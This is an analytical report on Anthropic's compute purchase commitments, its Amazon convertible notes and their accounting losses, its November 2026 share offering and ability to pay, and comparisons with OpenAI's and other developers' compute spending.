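The third premise therefore looks mostly false for the computing that Anthropic has already bought, but it may be closer to the truth for future orders. Anthropic has promised to spend far more per year from late 2027 than its customers paid in 2026, and suppliers and lenders may have accepted those promises partly because other suppliers had invested cash in Anthropic. It isn't possible to tell from current revenue whether the future demand will exist.

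Defenders of these deals can also point out that suppliers in many industries finance their customers. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers sometimes help airlines pay for planes. Anthropic's suppliers know its needs well, and they paid the same price for their shares in November as other investors.

Suppliers often finance their customers, but the arrangement can go wrong. In the late 1990s, makers of telephone equipment such as Lucent lent heavily to new phone companies, many of which failed before they had enough paying customers. Anthropic has far more revenue than those companies had, but it too has made commitments on the assumption that its sales will keep growing quickly.

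### Two values for the same notes

On 30 September 2026, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, $15.7 billion more than Anthropic's valuation of the same notes, $130.5 billion.

The notes convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, so each total implies a price per share:

| Valuation | Per share | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 September | $70.91 | $130.5 billion |
| Amazon, 30 September | $79.44 | $146.2 billion |
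| Public offering, 18 November | $83.00 | $152.8 billion |

Some difference is normal, because there was no market price in September and each company had to estimate one. Amazon's estimate considered expected share sales. Anthropic's also has to reflect its own credit risk, because the notes are debt it owes. Neither point obviously explains a gap as large as $15.7 billion.

Amazon valued its other Anthropic shares, which are nonvoting preferred shares, at a third price of about $56.40 each, or $92.5 billion in total. It could do so because accounting rules let it keep them near the last price it could observe, which was $58.90 in the May and June funding round. At the price Amazon used for the notes, these shares would have been worth about $130 billion.

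*Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reports that the public offering supported the higher estimates and that the shares stayed above $83 in their first week. But the public bought only about 8% of Anthropic's shares, and Amazon could hardly sell another 1.84 billion without pushing the price down.

### Why the notes produced such large losses

Anthropic reported net losses of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 and $23.3 billion for the third quarter, according to Rijo and EconoTimes. The $104 billion total is more than three times the company's revenue for those nine months. About $94.3 billion of the losses, or 91%, came from raising the recorded value of Amazon's notes.

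Amazon lent the money when Anthropic was worth far less, and the notes convert into shares at about $3.37 each. As the share price rose, the notes became more valuable. Anthropic has to record them as a debt at their current value and count any increase as a loss. A $1 rise in the share price adds $1.84 billion to both the debt and the loss.

Anthropic pays no cash when this happens. Its operating loss, which excludes the revaluation, was only $567 million in the third quarter, according to Rijo. Mowshowitz therefore treats the first-half loss as an accounting effect and the notes as effectively shares.

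That is a fair description of Anthropic's finances, but the notes come at the expense of its other shareholders. Amazon can exchange $6.2 billion of debt for shares worth $152.8 billion at the offering price, which leaves everyone else with a smaller part of the company. That gain is Amazon's reward for taking a large risk on a young business.

Amazon records gains on the notes in other comprehensive income, which is outside net profit, so its reported profit doesn't include a gain matching Anthropic's loss. The large gains in Amazon's reported profit come from its preferred shares. Adding Amazon's profit on Anthropic to Anthropic's loss therefore isn't very informative, because the two figures mostly concern different securities.

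The losses continued after the public offering. Because of Amazon's ownership limit, only notes covering about 293 million shares converted at that point. The rest became new notes, which can convert at the end of each quarter if Amazon has room under the limit. If the share price is still $83 at the end of December, Anthropic will have to record a further fourth-quarter loss of about $22 billion on the notes.

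After that, each $1 change in the share price will move Anthropic's results by about $1.5 billion until more notes convert. If the price falls, Anthropic will report a gain.

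## Whether Anthropic can pay, and why it commits years ahead

After its share sale in November 2026, Anthropic had enough money to make its committed payments into 2030 even if its sales stopped growing. To make them out of revenue and keep its margins, it would need average sales of about $193 billion a year, nearly three times its third-quarter level. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly explained why the company commits to compute before it has the sales to pay for it.

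### Ordering capacity before demand is known

Amodei said at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times business conference, on 3 December 2025 that AI companies face a "real dilemma" because they must invest in data centres without knowing how quickly AI's economic value will grow, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). Data centres take one to two years to build, so Anthropic had to decide then how much compute it would need in 2027, as Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* reports. Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it bought too little and could go bankrupt if it bought too much.

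Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, which made it very hard to forecast. Amodei said he would be "really dumb" to assume this pace would continue, and that he didn't know whether revenue a year later would be $20 billion or $50 billion, according to *Anthropic CEO weighs in on AI bubble talk and risk-taking among competitors*.

Amodei said Anthropic therefore tries to buy only as much compute as it could pay for in a "10th percentile" scenario, in which revenue is so low that the company sees only about a 10% chance of it being lower. According to The Decoder, he thought this would keep Anthropic safe "in almost all worlds" but accepted that some risk of a worse outcome remained.

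In February 2026 he gave a more extreme example, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2026). If Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of compute and its revenue came to $800 billion, no hedge could save it from bankruptcy. Growing fivefold instead of tenfold, or reaching the expected revenue a year late, would be enough to bankrupt it.

### An example with two outcomes

Suppose a company expects demand next year to be either $20 billion or $50 billion, the two figures Amodei mentioned. Each dollar of compute supports $2 of sales, and the company must pay for all the compute it orders. It also has $5 billion of other costs and $5 billion in cash.

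| Compute ordered | Result if demand is $20 billion | Result if demand is $50 billion | Sales turned away at high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5 billion profit | $5 billion profit | $30 billion |
| $20 billion | $5 billion loss | $15 billion profit | $10 billion |
| $25 billion | $10 billion loss | $20 billion profit | None |

If high and low demand are equally likely, all three orders earn $5 billion on average, so the company has no reason to take the extra risk. If the chance of low demand is only one in ten, the averages are $5 billion, $13 billion and $17 billion. The largest order then has the highest average, but it would bankrupt the company if demand turned out low. A company following Amodei's rule would order $20 billion, the most it could survive.

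Higher margins would let it order more, which is why Amodei said that Anthropic's margins determine the size of its buffer. More cash would also let it order more. If the company raised another $5 billion by selling shares, it could survive the $25 billion order too.

Anthropic's actual demand in 2026 was at or above the top of Amodei's range. The company had planned for less, so its service was unreliable in the spring and it paid high prices for short-term compute in the third quarter.

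How well the rule works depends on how accurate the forecast is. Anthropic hasn't published its 10th-percentile forecast, so outsiders can't check whether the commitments it signed in 2026 still follow the rule.

### Revenue, costs and cash

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025, but 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Zinner reports that the company attributes the change to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to.

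The table shows how unsteady that improvement has been. The first-quarter figures are the first-half totals minus the second quarter.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.3 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 71% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | $1.67 billion loss | $0.97 billion profit | $0.57 billion loss |

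The official third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion annualises to $67.8 billion, slightly above the $67.2 billion implied by earlier press reports.

The third-quarter operating loss includes a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching employees' donations. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted operating margin, which also excludes share-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The net loss was much larger than the operating loss, mostly because the paper value of Amazon's notes rose.

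Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but it may have picked up again in October. Anthropic put its run-rate revenue at about $81 billion on 31 October. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) calculates that it was about $71 billion a month earlier. Anthropic calculates run-rate revenue by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees, so one busy month can raise the figure a lot. Anthropic also warned that its growth would slow, possibly sharply.

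Anthropic may also lose some of this revenue. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months came from customers that violated its usage policy. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It went public in November, and the offering of 980 million shares at $83 each raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Existing shareholders received about $2 billion of that.

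Anthropic raised roughly $118 billion before fees, including the $26.0 billion that suppliers invested. This total seems to include about $12 billion from the banks' option to buy up to 15% more shares. Adding the $118 billion to the September figure gives about $265 billion, before subtracting fees and whatever Anthropic has spent since.

### The first year of payments

According to the prospectus, $70.7 billion of committed payments fall due between October 2026 and September 2027, slightly more than Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. Revenue at that rate would leave nothing for salaries or other costs.

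Cape Fear Advisors calculated two paths for revenue over the same four quarters. Revenue reaches $193.6 billion if sales keep growing at the third quarter's pace, and $81.7 billion on a slower path, which matches a growth rate that falls by about two thirds every quarter. October's sales make the slower path look too pessimistic, because that month's rate would bring in about $81 billion a year with no further growth.

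Anthropic's costs other than compute, donations and pay in shares were about $4.6 billion in the third quarter, or $18.5 billion a year. On the slower path, it would therefore be about $7.5 billion short over the year, which it could easily cover with the roughly $265 billion it has available.

Paying these bills with 55% of revenue would be harder, because Anthropic would need about $129 billion in revenue over the four quarters, well above the slower path but well below the faster one.

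### Payments to the end of 2030

Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments between October 2026 and December 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. If compute takes 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $193 billion a year.

This calculation makes several assumptions:

- The $451.6 billion includes the $70.7 billion due in the first year.
- All the conditional deals go ahead, and neither side ends the SpaceX agreements early.
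- Anthropic buys no compute beyond what it has already committed to.
- It pays for compute at about the same time as it records the expense.
- Compute takes 55% of revenue on average, and Anthropic uses none of its savings.

The table varies the payments and the compute share. Amounts are average yearly revenue needed, in billions of dollars.

| Yearly compute payments | 45% of revenue | 55% of revenue | 70% of revenue |
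|---|---|---|---|
| $80 billion (a quarter less) | 177 | 145 | 114 |
| $106 billion (as committed) | 236 | 193 | 152 |
| $133 billion (a quarter more) | 295 | 241 | 190 |

If Anthropic spent a larger share of its revenue on compute, it would need less revenue to pay for the same compute, but its margin would be thinner. At 70%, it would roughly break even before stock-based pay, because its other cash costs were 27% of revenue in the third quarter.

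The lowest row is close to what Anthropic would pay if it left SpaceX as soon as it could, provided the schedule counts the SpaceX agreements at their maximum. The highest row is more likely. Anthropic has also agreed to buy an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of capacity at prices it has yet to fix. If half of that fell due before 2031, it would add about $19 billion a year. Mowshowitz also expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has signed for.

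Anthropic's revenue could average $193 billion a year without growing as fast as it did in 2026. Sales are now $17 billion a quarter, and it would be enough for them to rise by about $3.5 billion every quarter. They rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. With steady increases of $3.5 billion, revenue would be about $172 billion in 2028, less than the $190 billion to $200 billion that Anthropic projects for that year, according to Parekh.

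Revenue would reach about $284 billion in 2030. That is within the $250 billion to $350 billion range of PitchBook's June 2026 base case, and far above the $150 billion to $200 billion range of its bear case. To meet its present commitments, Anthropic therefore needs something close to what PitchBook's analyst considered a normal outcome.

Payments rise to an average of $117 billion a year after September 2027, so on this steady path Anthropic would spend about $44 billion more on compute in the first two years than 55% of its revenue would cover. It could pay the difference from savings until revenue caught up.

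In a much worse case, sales would stay at their third-quarter level through 2030. Anthropic would receive about $288 billion and owe $452 billion for compute and $79 billion for other costs, assuming the other costs also stayed flat. The gap of about $242 billion would use up nearly all of its $265 billion. If Anthropic also had to pay for half of the capacity with no fixed price in that period, it would run out of money around the middle of 2030.

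So Anthropic is unlikely to go bankrupt in the next two or three years just because growth stops. But it would have spent its investors' money on capacity it couldn't fill, with another $449 billion due after 2030. Its share price would probably fall long before then, and its lenders might ask for better protection.

Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, similarly judges that Anthropic can easily pay if revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for Claude Code and its other products is close to saturation. *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports a PitchBook analyst's warning that spending more than $600 billion before 2031 without matching revenue could cut his valuation of the company from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion. This comparison is more reassuring, because Anthropic's commitments for that period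 are well below $600 billion.

### Why sign before going public

Anthropic signed most of its large contracts in the eight months before its share sale, and many of them last six years or more. Amodei's argument explains why it signed early but not why the contracts are so long, since a data centre that takes two years to build could in principle come with a three-year contract. The long terms have more to do with price and with suppliers, who need many years of promised income before they can borrow.

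The scarcity of compute is a good reason to sign early. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that "the market for compute is intensely competitive" and that suppliers with their own AI products could put their own needs first, Forlini reports.

By waiting and buying short-term compute in the third quarter, Anthropic may have paid around 50% more than it would have for similar capacity under long contracts. If compute had taken the same share of revenue as in the second quarter, Anthropic's bill would have been about $8.2 billion instead of $9.9 billion. If short-term compute, which cost $5.0 billion, accounted for the whole $1.7 billion difference, similar capacity under long contracts would have cost about $3.3 billion. The premium could be smaller if Anthropic also used more compute for training that quarter, or larger if its models had become cheaper to run.

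**Delay also reduces sales.** Parekh quotes The Information's claim that every server Anthropic plugs in sooner "could be wildly profitable". The claim rests on the estimates for the Louisiana campus of $1.3 billion in monthly revenue and about $200 million in monthly chip costs, which imply a gross margin of about 85%.

The estimate of $1.3 billion a month equals about $64 billion a year per gigawatt, which is plausible for servers used only to serve customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $67.8 billion in the third quarter, when it probably had 2.5 to 4 gigawatts. The company had projected that training would cost more than twice as much as serving customers in 2026. If only a third of its capacity served customers, its revenue per gigawatt of that capacity was $51 billion to $81 billion a year.

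But Anthropic can't use all its servers that way, because it has to keep training new models to hold on to its customers. Across the whole company, compute cost 58% of revenue in the third quarter, which leaves 42% instead of 85%. The high margin also depends on unmet demand, because an extra server earns almost nothing once customers have all the capacity they want. The claim is therefore a much better argument for opening a site a few months early in 2027 than for paying for one in 2033.

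**Investors wanted Anthropic to have compute lined up.** At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so buyers were paying mostly for future growth, which requires more compute. The contracts probably helped the sale, or at least did not hurt it much. The price was above the $70 to $78 range Anthropic had proposed, and the shares closed about 17% higher on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Some investors stayed away. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald called the valuation "too rich for our tastes" (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*).

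Signing first also meant that Anthropic negotiated before it had the money. With $265 billion available, it might not have agreed to a 9% interest rate on Broadcom's notes, and its landlords might have asked for fewer guarantees.

**Chip prices are likely to fall**, which is the best argument against long contracts. According to TechDefused, Amodei said a cautious buyer should assume that faster and cheaper chips will arrive within a year and make older ones less valuable. As the Nscale example showed, a six-year contract at a fixed price could cost several times the market rate by its final year.

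Anthropic has reduced this risk in part of its plan, Anthropic Direct, by securing buildings early but waiting to order chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to the prospectus as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. This approach makes sense because power and buildings take longest to arrange and lose value slowly. It does less to reduce the risk from the TPU racks that Anthropic has already agreed to lease for five years.

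Growth could slow further, and Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily than Anthropic can get out of its compute deals. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. This shifts some of the risk to them, but each discount lowers revenue.

Price cuts and contractual discounts already reduced revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Since most of the compute bill is fixed, falling prices hurt margins quickly. If Anthropic had charged 20% less in the third quarter for the same usage, compute would have taken 73% of revenue instead of 58%.

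Anthropic had good reason to sign early for capacity due by 2028. Its long building leases are also easy to defend, as long as it can find a use for the power. The five- and six-year chip contracts are the riskiest because they fix today's price for equipment that will soon be out of date. Anthropic may have had little choice, because its suppliers' lenders wanted contracts about as long as the life of the chips.

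### What Anthropic could do in a shortfall

If Anthropic's revenue fell well short of its plans, the company could cut its payments or find more money. The table gives rough amounts for the main options.

| Option | Amount | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| End the SpaceX agreements in 2027 | Up to about $100 billion saved | Loses capacity that is already running |
| Pay rent to Broadcom in notes | Up to $42 billion | 9% interest, and some defaults could block it |
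| Draw financing from Amazon | Up to $15 billion | Anthropic must first meet targets for compute capacity |
| Draw financing from Google | $10 billion to $20 billion | Google can delay it if revenue misses targets |
| Sell 5% more shares | About $75 billion at the November offering price | The price would probably be much lower |

Leaving the SpaceX deal is the most useful of these options, because Anthropic can do it without anyone's consent and it works best when Anthropic has spare capacity. It would also remove the most expensive compute first.

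Anthropic could also delay or avoid some spending. It can postpone chip orders for its leased buildings, cancel Microsoft capacity that arrives late, and decline optional capacity. Smaller suppliers might fail to raise financing, which would release Anthropic from its deals with them. All of this would help with payments after 2027 much more than with the $70.7 billion due before then.

Training uses most of Anthropic's compute, but cutting back on it would save less than that share suggests, because the company would still owe rent and minimum payments on the idle machines. The cut would mainly let Anthropic serve more customers or avoid ordering more chips, and in a slump there might not be more customers to serve.

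Anthropic could also try to rent spare capacity to other companies, if its contracts allow it. In late 2026, many companies would have rented it. If demand fell only for Claude, perhaps because customers had moved to a rival, other companies would still want capacity, and the rival might be one of them. Renting it out would be harder if demand for all AI fell, because other developers would be trying to get rid of capacity at the same time.

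Selling shares has the same weakness. Anthropic raised its money in November while investors were eager, even though the main US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows on the day its shares began trading. If its share price fell by 80%, Anthropic would have to sell new shares equal to about a quarter of its existing shares to raise $75 billion.

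## How Anthropic's commitments compare with those of OpenAI and other AI companies

OpenAI plans to spend considerably more on compute through 2030 than Anthropic has committed over the same period. Anthropic's $900.9 billion total is larger than any of OpenAI's 2026 forecasts, but about half of it is due after 2030, the last year those forecasts cover.

### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison has to cover the same years, but OpenAI's forecasts end in 2030, the tally covers about ten years, and Anthropic's prospectus runs to 2045.

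A fair comparison has to count the same kind of commitment for each company. OpenAI's best-known figures are forecasts that include capacity it hasn't ordered yet, while Anthropic's are mostly signed contracts, which exclude future orders but include some capacity it might cancel. The comparison should also separate owned computers from rented ones, because a company that buys its chips reports the cost very differently from one that rents them.

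Revenue is also hard to compare. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that when a business buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and pays for the computing. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of what customers paid Microsoft for its models and did not pay for that computing. Since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of those sales. Anthropic's revenue and compute bill therefore look larger than they would under OpenAI's arrangement.

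### OpenAI's forecasts

In late 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The investor Tomasz Tunguz counted $1.15 trillion in OpenAI's deals for 2025 to 2035. That included $540 billion for Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD, though the price of the Broadcom deal was an estimate because the companies had not disclosed it. OpenAI's annual revenue was then about $12 billion, according to The Decoder.

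In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a figure of about $600 billion by 2030, much lower than its earlier $1.4 trillion. The drop probably comes more from a change in what the figure counts than from cancelled deals. Spread over the 30 gigawatts that OpenAI wants by 2030, $1.4 trillion is $47 billion per gigawatt, close to Parekh's rule of thumb for the cost of building a data centre and filling it with chips. The $1.4 trillion therefore looks like the full cost of the capacity, while the $600 billion is what OpenAI would pay by 2030.

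In July, Hess (2026) wrote that OpenAI's forecast for compute spending had reportedly risen again, from $600 billion to $750 billion. 龙 gives the earlier forecast as $665 billion, which suggests that OpenAI had already raised it once since February.

The highest figure comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. It put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, the Financial Times reported in September. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that this category may be broader than the one OpenAI used in February. A broader category could also explain why two figures from the same month differ by $106 billion.

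In the presentation, OpenAI projects that its revenue will rise from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. At a steady growth rate, revenue over the five years would total about $760 billion, less than the compute bill alone. OpenAI expects negative free cash flow of $278 billion over the period, meaning it will spend that much more cash than it brings in, compared with the $305 billion it expected in May. Stan says the shortfall shrank while planned spending grew because partners finance much of the construction, much as Broadcom and its lenders do for Anthropic.

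OpenAI has also filed to go public, but confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Investors therefore have no schedule of its obligations like the one in Anthropic's prospectus.

The closest substitute is an estimate by Mark Moerdler of the research firm Bernstein, reported in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026). Moerdler added up OpenAI's disclosed deals in November and reached $614 billion through 2030, with yearly spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031. The estimate assumes every contract goes ahead on time. The total is 18% below the $750 billion forecast and 28% below the $856 billion one, so OpenAI presumably has yet to sign contracts for some of what it plans to buy.

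### OpenAI's suppliers

OpenAI's deals are about as varied as Anthropic's. The table compares Tunguz's 2025 figures with later reports, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Supplier | 2025 count | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | About $300 billion; 6 gigawatts in total |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | About $250 billion |
| Amazon | $38 billion | $138 billion over eight years, including 2 gigawatts of Trainium |
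| Broadcom | $350 billion (estimate for 10 gigawatts) | First 1.3 gigawatts in Broadcom's 2027 financial year |
| Nvidia | $100 billion | — |
| AMD | $90 billion | — |
| CoreWeave | — | Up to $22.4 billion |
| Cerebras | — | Over $10 billion for 0.75 gigawatts, through 2028 |

The Cerebras figures come from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). Cerebras makes its own AI chips and hosts them for OpenAI, which wants faster responses from its models.

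Most of Oracle's 6 gigawatts were still in development in September, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*. A $300 billion contract would make up nearly half of Oracle's $638 billion backlog, while Anthropic's minimum is about 19% of the backlog at Amazon's cloud business. Oracle would therefore suffer much more if OpenAI could not pay than Amazon would if Anthropic could not.

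OpenAI's Amazon deal also supports the view that Anthropic has committed to only a modest part of the capacity Amazon announced. If the $100 billion that OpenAI added after 2025 pays mainly for the 2 gigawatts of Trainium, the price is about $6.3 billion per gigawatt per year. At that rate, 5 gigawatts would cost Anthropic more than $300 billion over ten years, almost three times its $110 billion minimum.

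Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, AMD and CoreWeave sell to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one company's order can leave less capacity for the other.

OpenAI is also starting to build. In July it pledged $20 billion for Camellia, a data-centre project in Georgia that is due to receive 3.2 gigawatts of power between 2028 and 2032. 钛媒体's *OpenAI上调云服务支出预测至7500亿美元，斥资300亿美元建数据中心* reports that the cost could exceed $30 billion. At $30 billion, the project would cost about $9.4 billion per gigawatt, roughly the same as Fluidstack's buildings, so the figure probably excludes the chips.

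### Anthropic and OpenAI side by side

The next table sets out the main figures for both companies. Anthropic's 2026 figures are actual results, while OpenAI's are its own plans.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, as reported in September 2026 | Over $65 billion | Over $40 billion |
| Revenue in 2026 | $33.2 billion in nine months | About $36 billion for the full year |
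| Compute spending in 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Compute spending in 2026 | About $19 billion in nine months | About $50 billion for the full year |
| Capacity at the end of 2025 | About 1.4 gigawatts | 1.9 gigawatts |
| Future capacity | At least 14.8 gigawatts signed since October 2025, plus 1 to 2 from before | Target of 30 gigawatts by 2030 |

Anthropic's revenue has since risen. Its third-quarter sales were twelve times those of a year earlier (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*), and its annualised revenue was about $81 billion by the end of October.

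Part of Anthropic's lead comes from its accounting. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months came through cloud marketplaces. If it had counted only 20% of those sales, as OpenAI once did, its $65 billion figure would fall to about $42 billion, roughly level with OpenAI's. But that adjustment would leave out money that customers paid for Claude. Adding Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models to OpenAI's revenue would be a better way to compare demand for the two companies' models, and it would also narrow the gap.

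Spending is also an imperfect guide to capacity. In 2025 Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing but ended the year with about three quarters as much power capacity. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or may pay less because it uses more Trainium chips and TPUs. If the chips explain most of the gap, comparing dollar commitments understates how much compute Anthropic is getting.

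The 1.4-gigawatt figure may also be wrong. Blockport attributed it to Anthropic, but Epoch AI traces it to an OpenAI memo for investors. Epoch AI based its estimate of Anthropic's chips on that memo, so the estimate does not independently confirm the figure.

The ranking in dollars depends on which totals go into it:

| Comparison | Anthropic | OpenAI | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tally and OpenAI's forecast | $517 billion over about ten years | $750 billion through 2030 | OpenAI, by 45% |
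| The prospectus and the same forecast | $900.9 billion through 2045 | $750 billion through 2030 | Anthropic, by 20% |
| The prospectus and the July presentation | $900.9 billion through 2045 | $856 billion, 2026 to 2030 | Anthropic, by 5% |
| Signed deals through 2030 | About $470 billion | $614 billion | OpenAI, by 31% |

Anthropic comes out ahead if the prospectus total replaces the tally, but only because that total includes 15 more years of payments. The last row is the fairest comparison. Its Anthropic figure adds the $19 billion that Anthropic spent on compute earlier in 2026 to the $451.6 billion of commitments that EconoTimes reported for October 2026 through 2030. The true gap may be wider, because Bernstein could count only deals that OpenAI or its suppliers had disclosed, while Anthropic had to report all its obligations.

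OpenAI also stays ahead if the comparison runs one year longer, through 2031. Its deals would then total $798 billion. Anthropic's would total about $590 billion if its 2031 payments matched its annual average of $117 billion for late 2027 to 2030.

The gap between OpenAI's 30 gigawatts and Anthropic's 14.8 is probably smaller than it looks. OpenAI's figure is a target. Its deals with Oracle, Amazon and Cerebras cover 8.75 gigawatts, although its large Microsoft contract has no published capacity. Anthropic's figure comes from signed deals and excludes most or all of the 10 gigawatts of TPUs that Broadcom expects to supply in 2028. If Anthropic orders all of those, its total would be about 25 gigawatts.

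### Companies that build for themselves

Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of the computers they use, so their costs appear mainly as capital spending, which is spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put AI capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data-centre fleets, at nearly $700 billion for 2026. This one-year total exceeds everything Anthropic has committed to pay from October 2026 to the end of 2030.

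Capital spending and rental commitments can't be added together, because they often pay for the same machines. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips and rents them to an AI developer for $3 billion a year over five years. The cloud company reports $10 billion of capital spending, and the developer reports a $15 billion commitment. Adding the two gives $25 billion, which counts the same chips twice. Amazon's spending on Trainium and Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon overlap in this way. So do OpenAI's payments to Oracle and the roughly $70 billion of net capital spending that Oracle expects in its 2027 financial year.

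Ranking them is misleading too. A third company that bought the same chips for its own use would have as much compute as the developer, but its figure would be $10 billion instead of $15 billion, because the developer's figure also covers electricity, staff and the cloud company's profit.

OpenAI's capital spending is a poor measure of how much compute it uses. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, reports that the company has no debt and capital spending of only $46 million a quarter. Anthropic averaged about $240 million a quarter in the first half of 2026. Ranked by capital spending, Anthropic would be far ahead of OpenAI, and both would be far behind Google.

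The hyperscalers also buy equipment for advertising systems, ordinary cloud customers and rival AI developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses slightly under half of the company's AI compute. Some of the rest goes to Anthropic.

Comparing the compute that each developer actually uses avoids most of these problems. Epoch AI estimated it for December 2025, in millions of Nvidia H100 equivalents:

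| Developer | Central estimate | Likely range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's own fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's own fleet |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX's own fleet |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their machines. DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI, and Meta's lab may have had more than Anthropic.

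The five developers used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide. Ownership was much more concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have to convince those companies that renting out capacity pays better than using it for their own AI projects.

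The distinction between companies that build their own capacity and companies that rent it has since become less clear. Meta began renting some outside capacity in late 2025, and SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. When SpaceX handed Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026, SpaceX's own AI business lost the use of those GPUs, but the company's capital spending did not change.

### Chinese laboratories

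Chinese AI developers have far less compute. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips, so Huawei's output understates their total compute.

eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a summit hosted by Tsinghua University that US laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. If that ratio held for OpenAI at the end of 2025, a leading Chinese laboratory would have had at most about 170,000 H100 equivalents, roughly 15% of what Anthropic had.

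Chinese companies also have less revenue to pay for compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the six leading Chinese companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. OpenAI and Anthropic had about $105 billion of annualised revenue in August 2026, which would put the six Chinese companies at around $10 billion a year. Anthropic's annualised compute bill for the third quarter was about four times that.

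### Whether OpenAI's early commitments give it an advantage

OpenAI's executives say their early deals have given the company an advantage over competitors. Kim agrees in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, arguing that Altman was probably right and that Anthropic is likely to suffer for underestimating demand. In December 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had criticised unnamed rivals for "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks.

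Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports one of Kim's points, since the company ran short of capacity in the spring and then paid SpaceX a premium for more. OpenAI may also have got better prices by signing early. Tunguz estimates that its Oracle contract is worth $60 billion a year at full size. If that pays for all 6 gigawatts, the price is $10 billion per gigawatt per year, compared with about $16 billion for Anthropic's recent Nscale and Lambda deals. The saving would be smaller if the $300 billion covers only part of Oracle's capacity.

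But early contracts haven't given OpenAI enough compute. In September, a person familiar with its data told the New York Times' DealBook that the company still felt severely short. A contract signed in 2025 is little help in 2026 if the data centre isn't finished. Anthropic has found other ways to get capacity soon, and Broadcom expects to supply about four times as many gigawatts of chips to Anthropic as to OpenAI in 2027.

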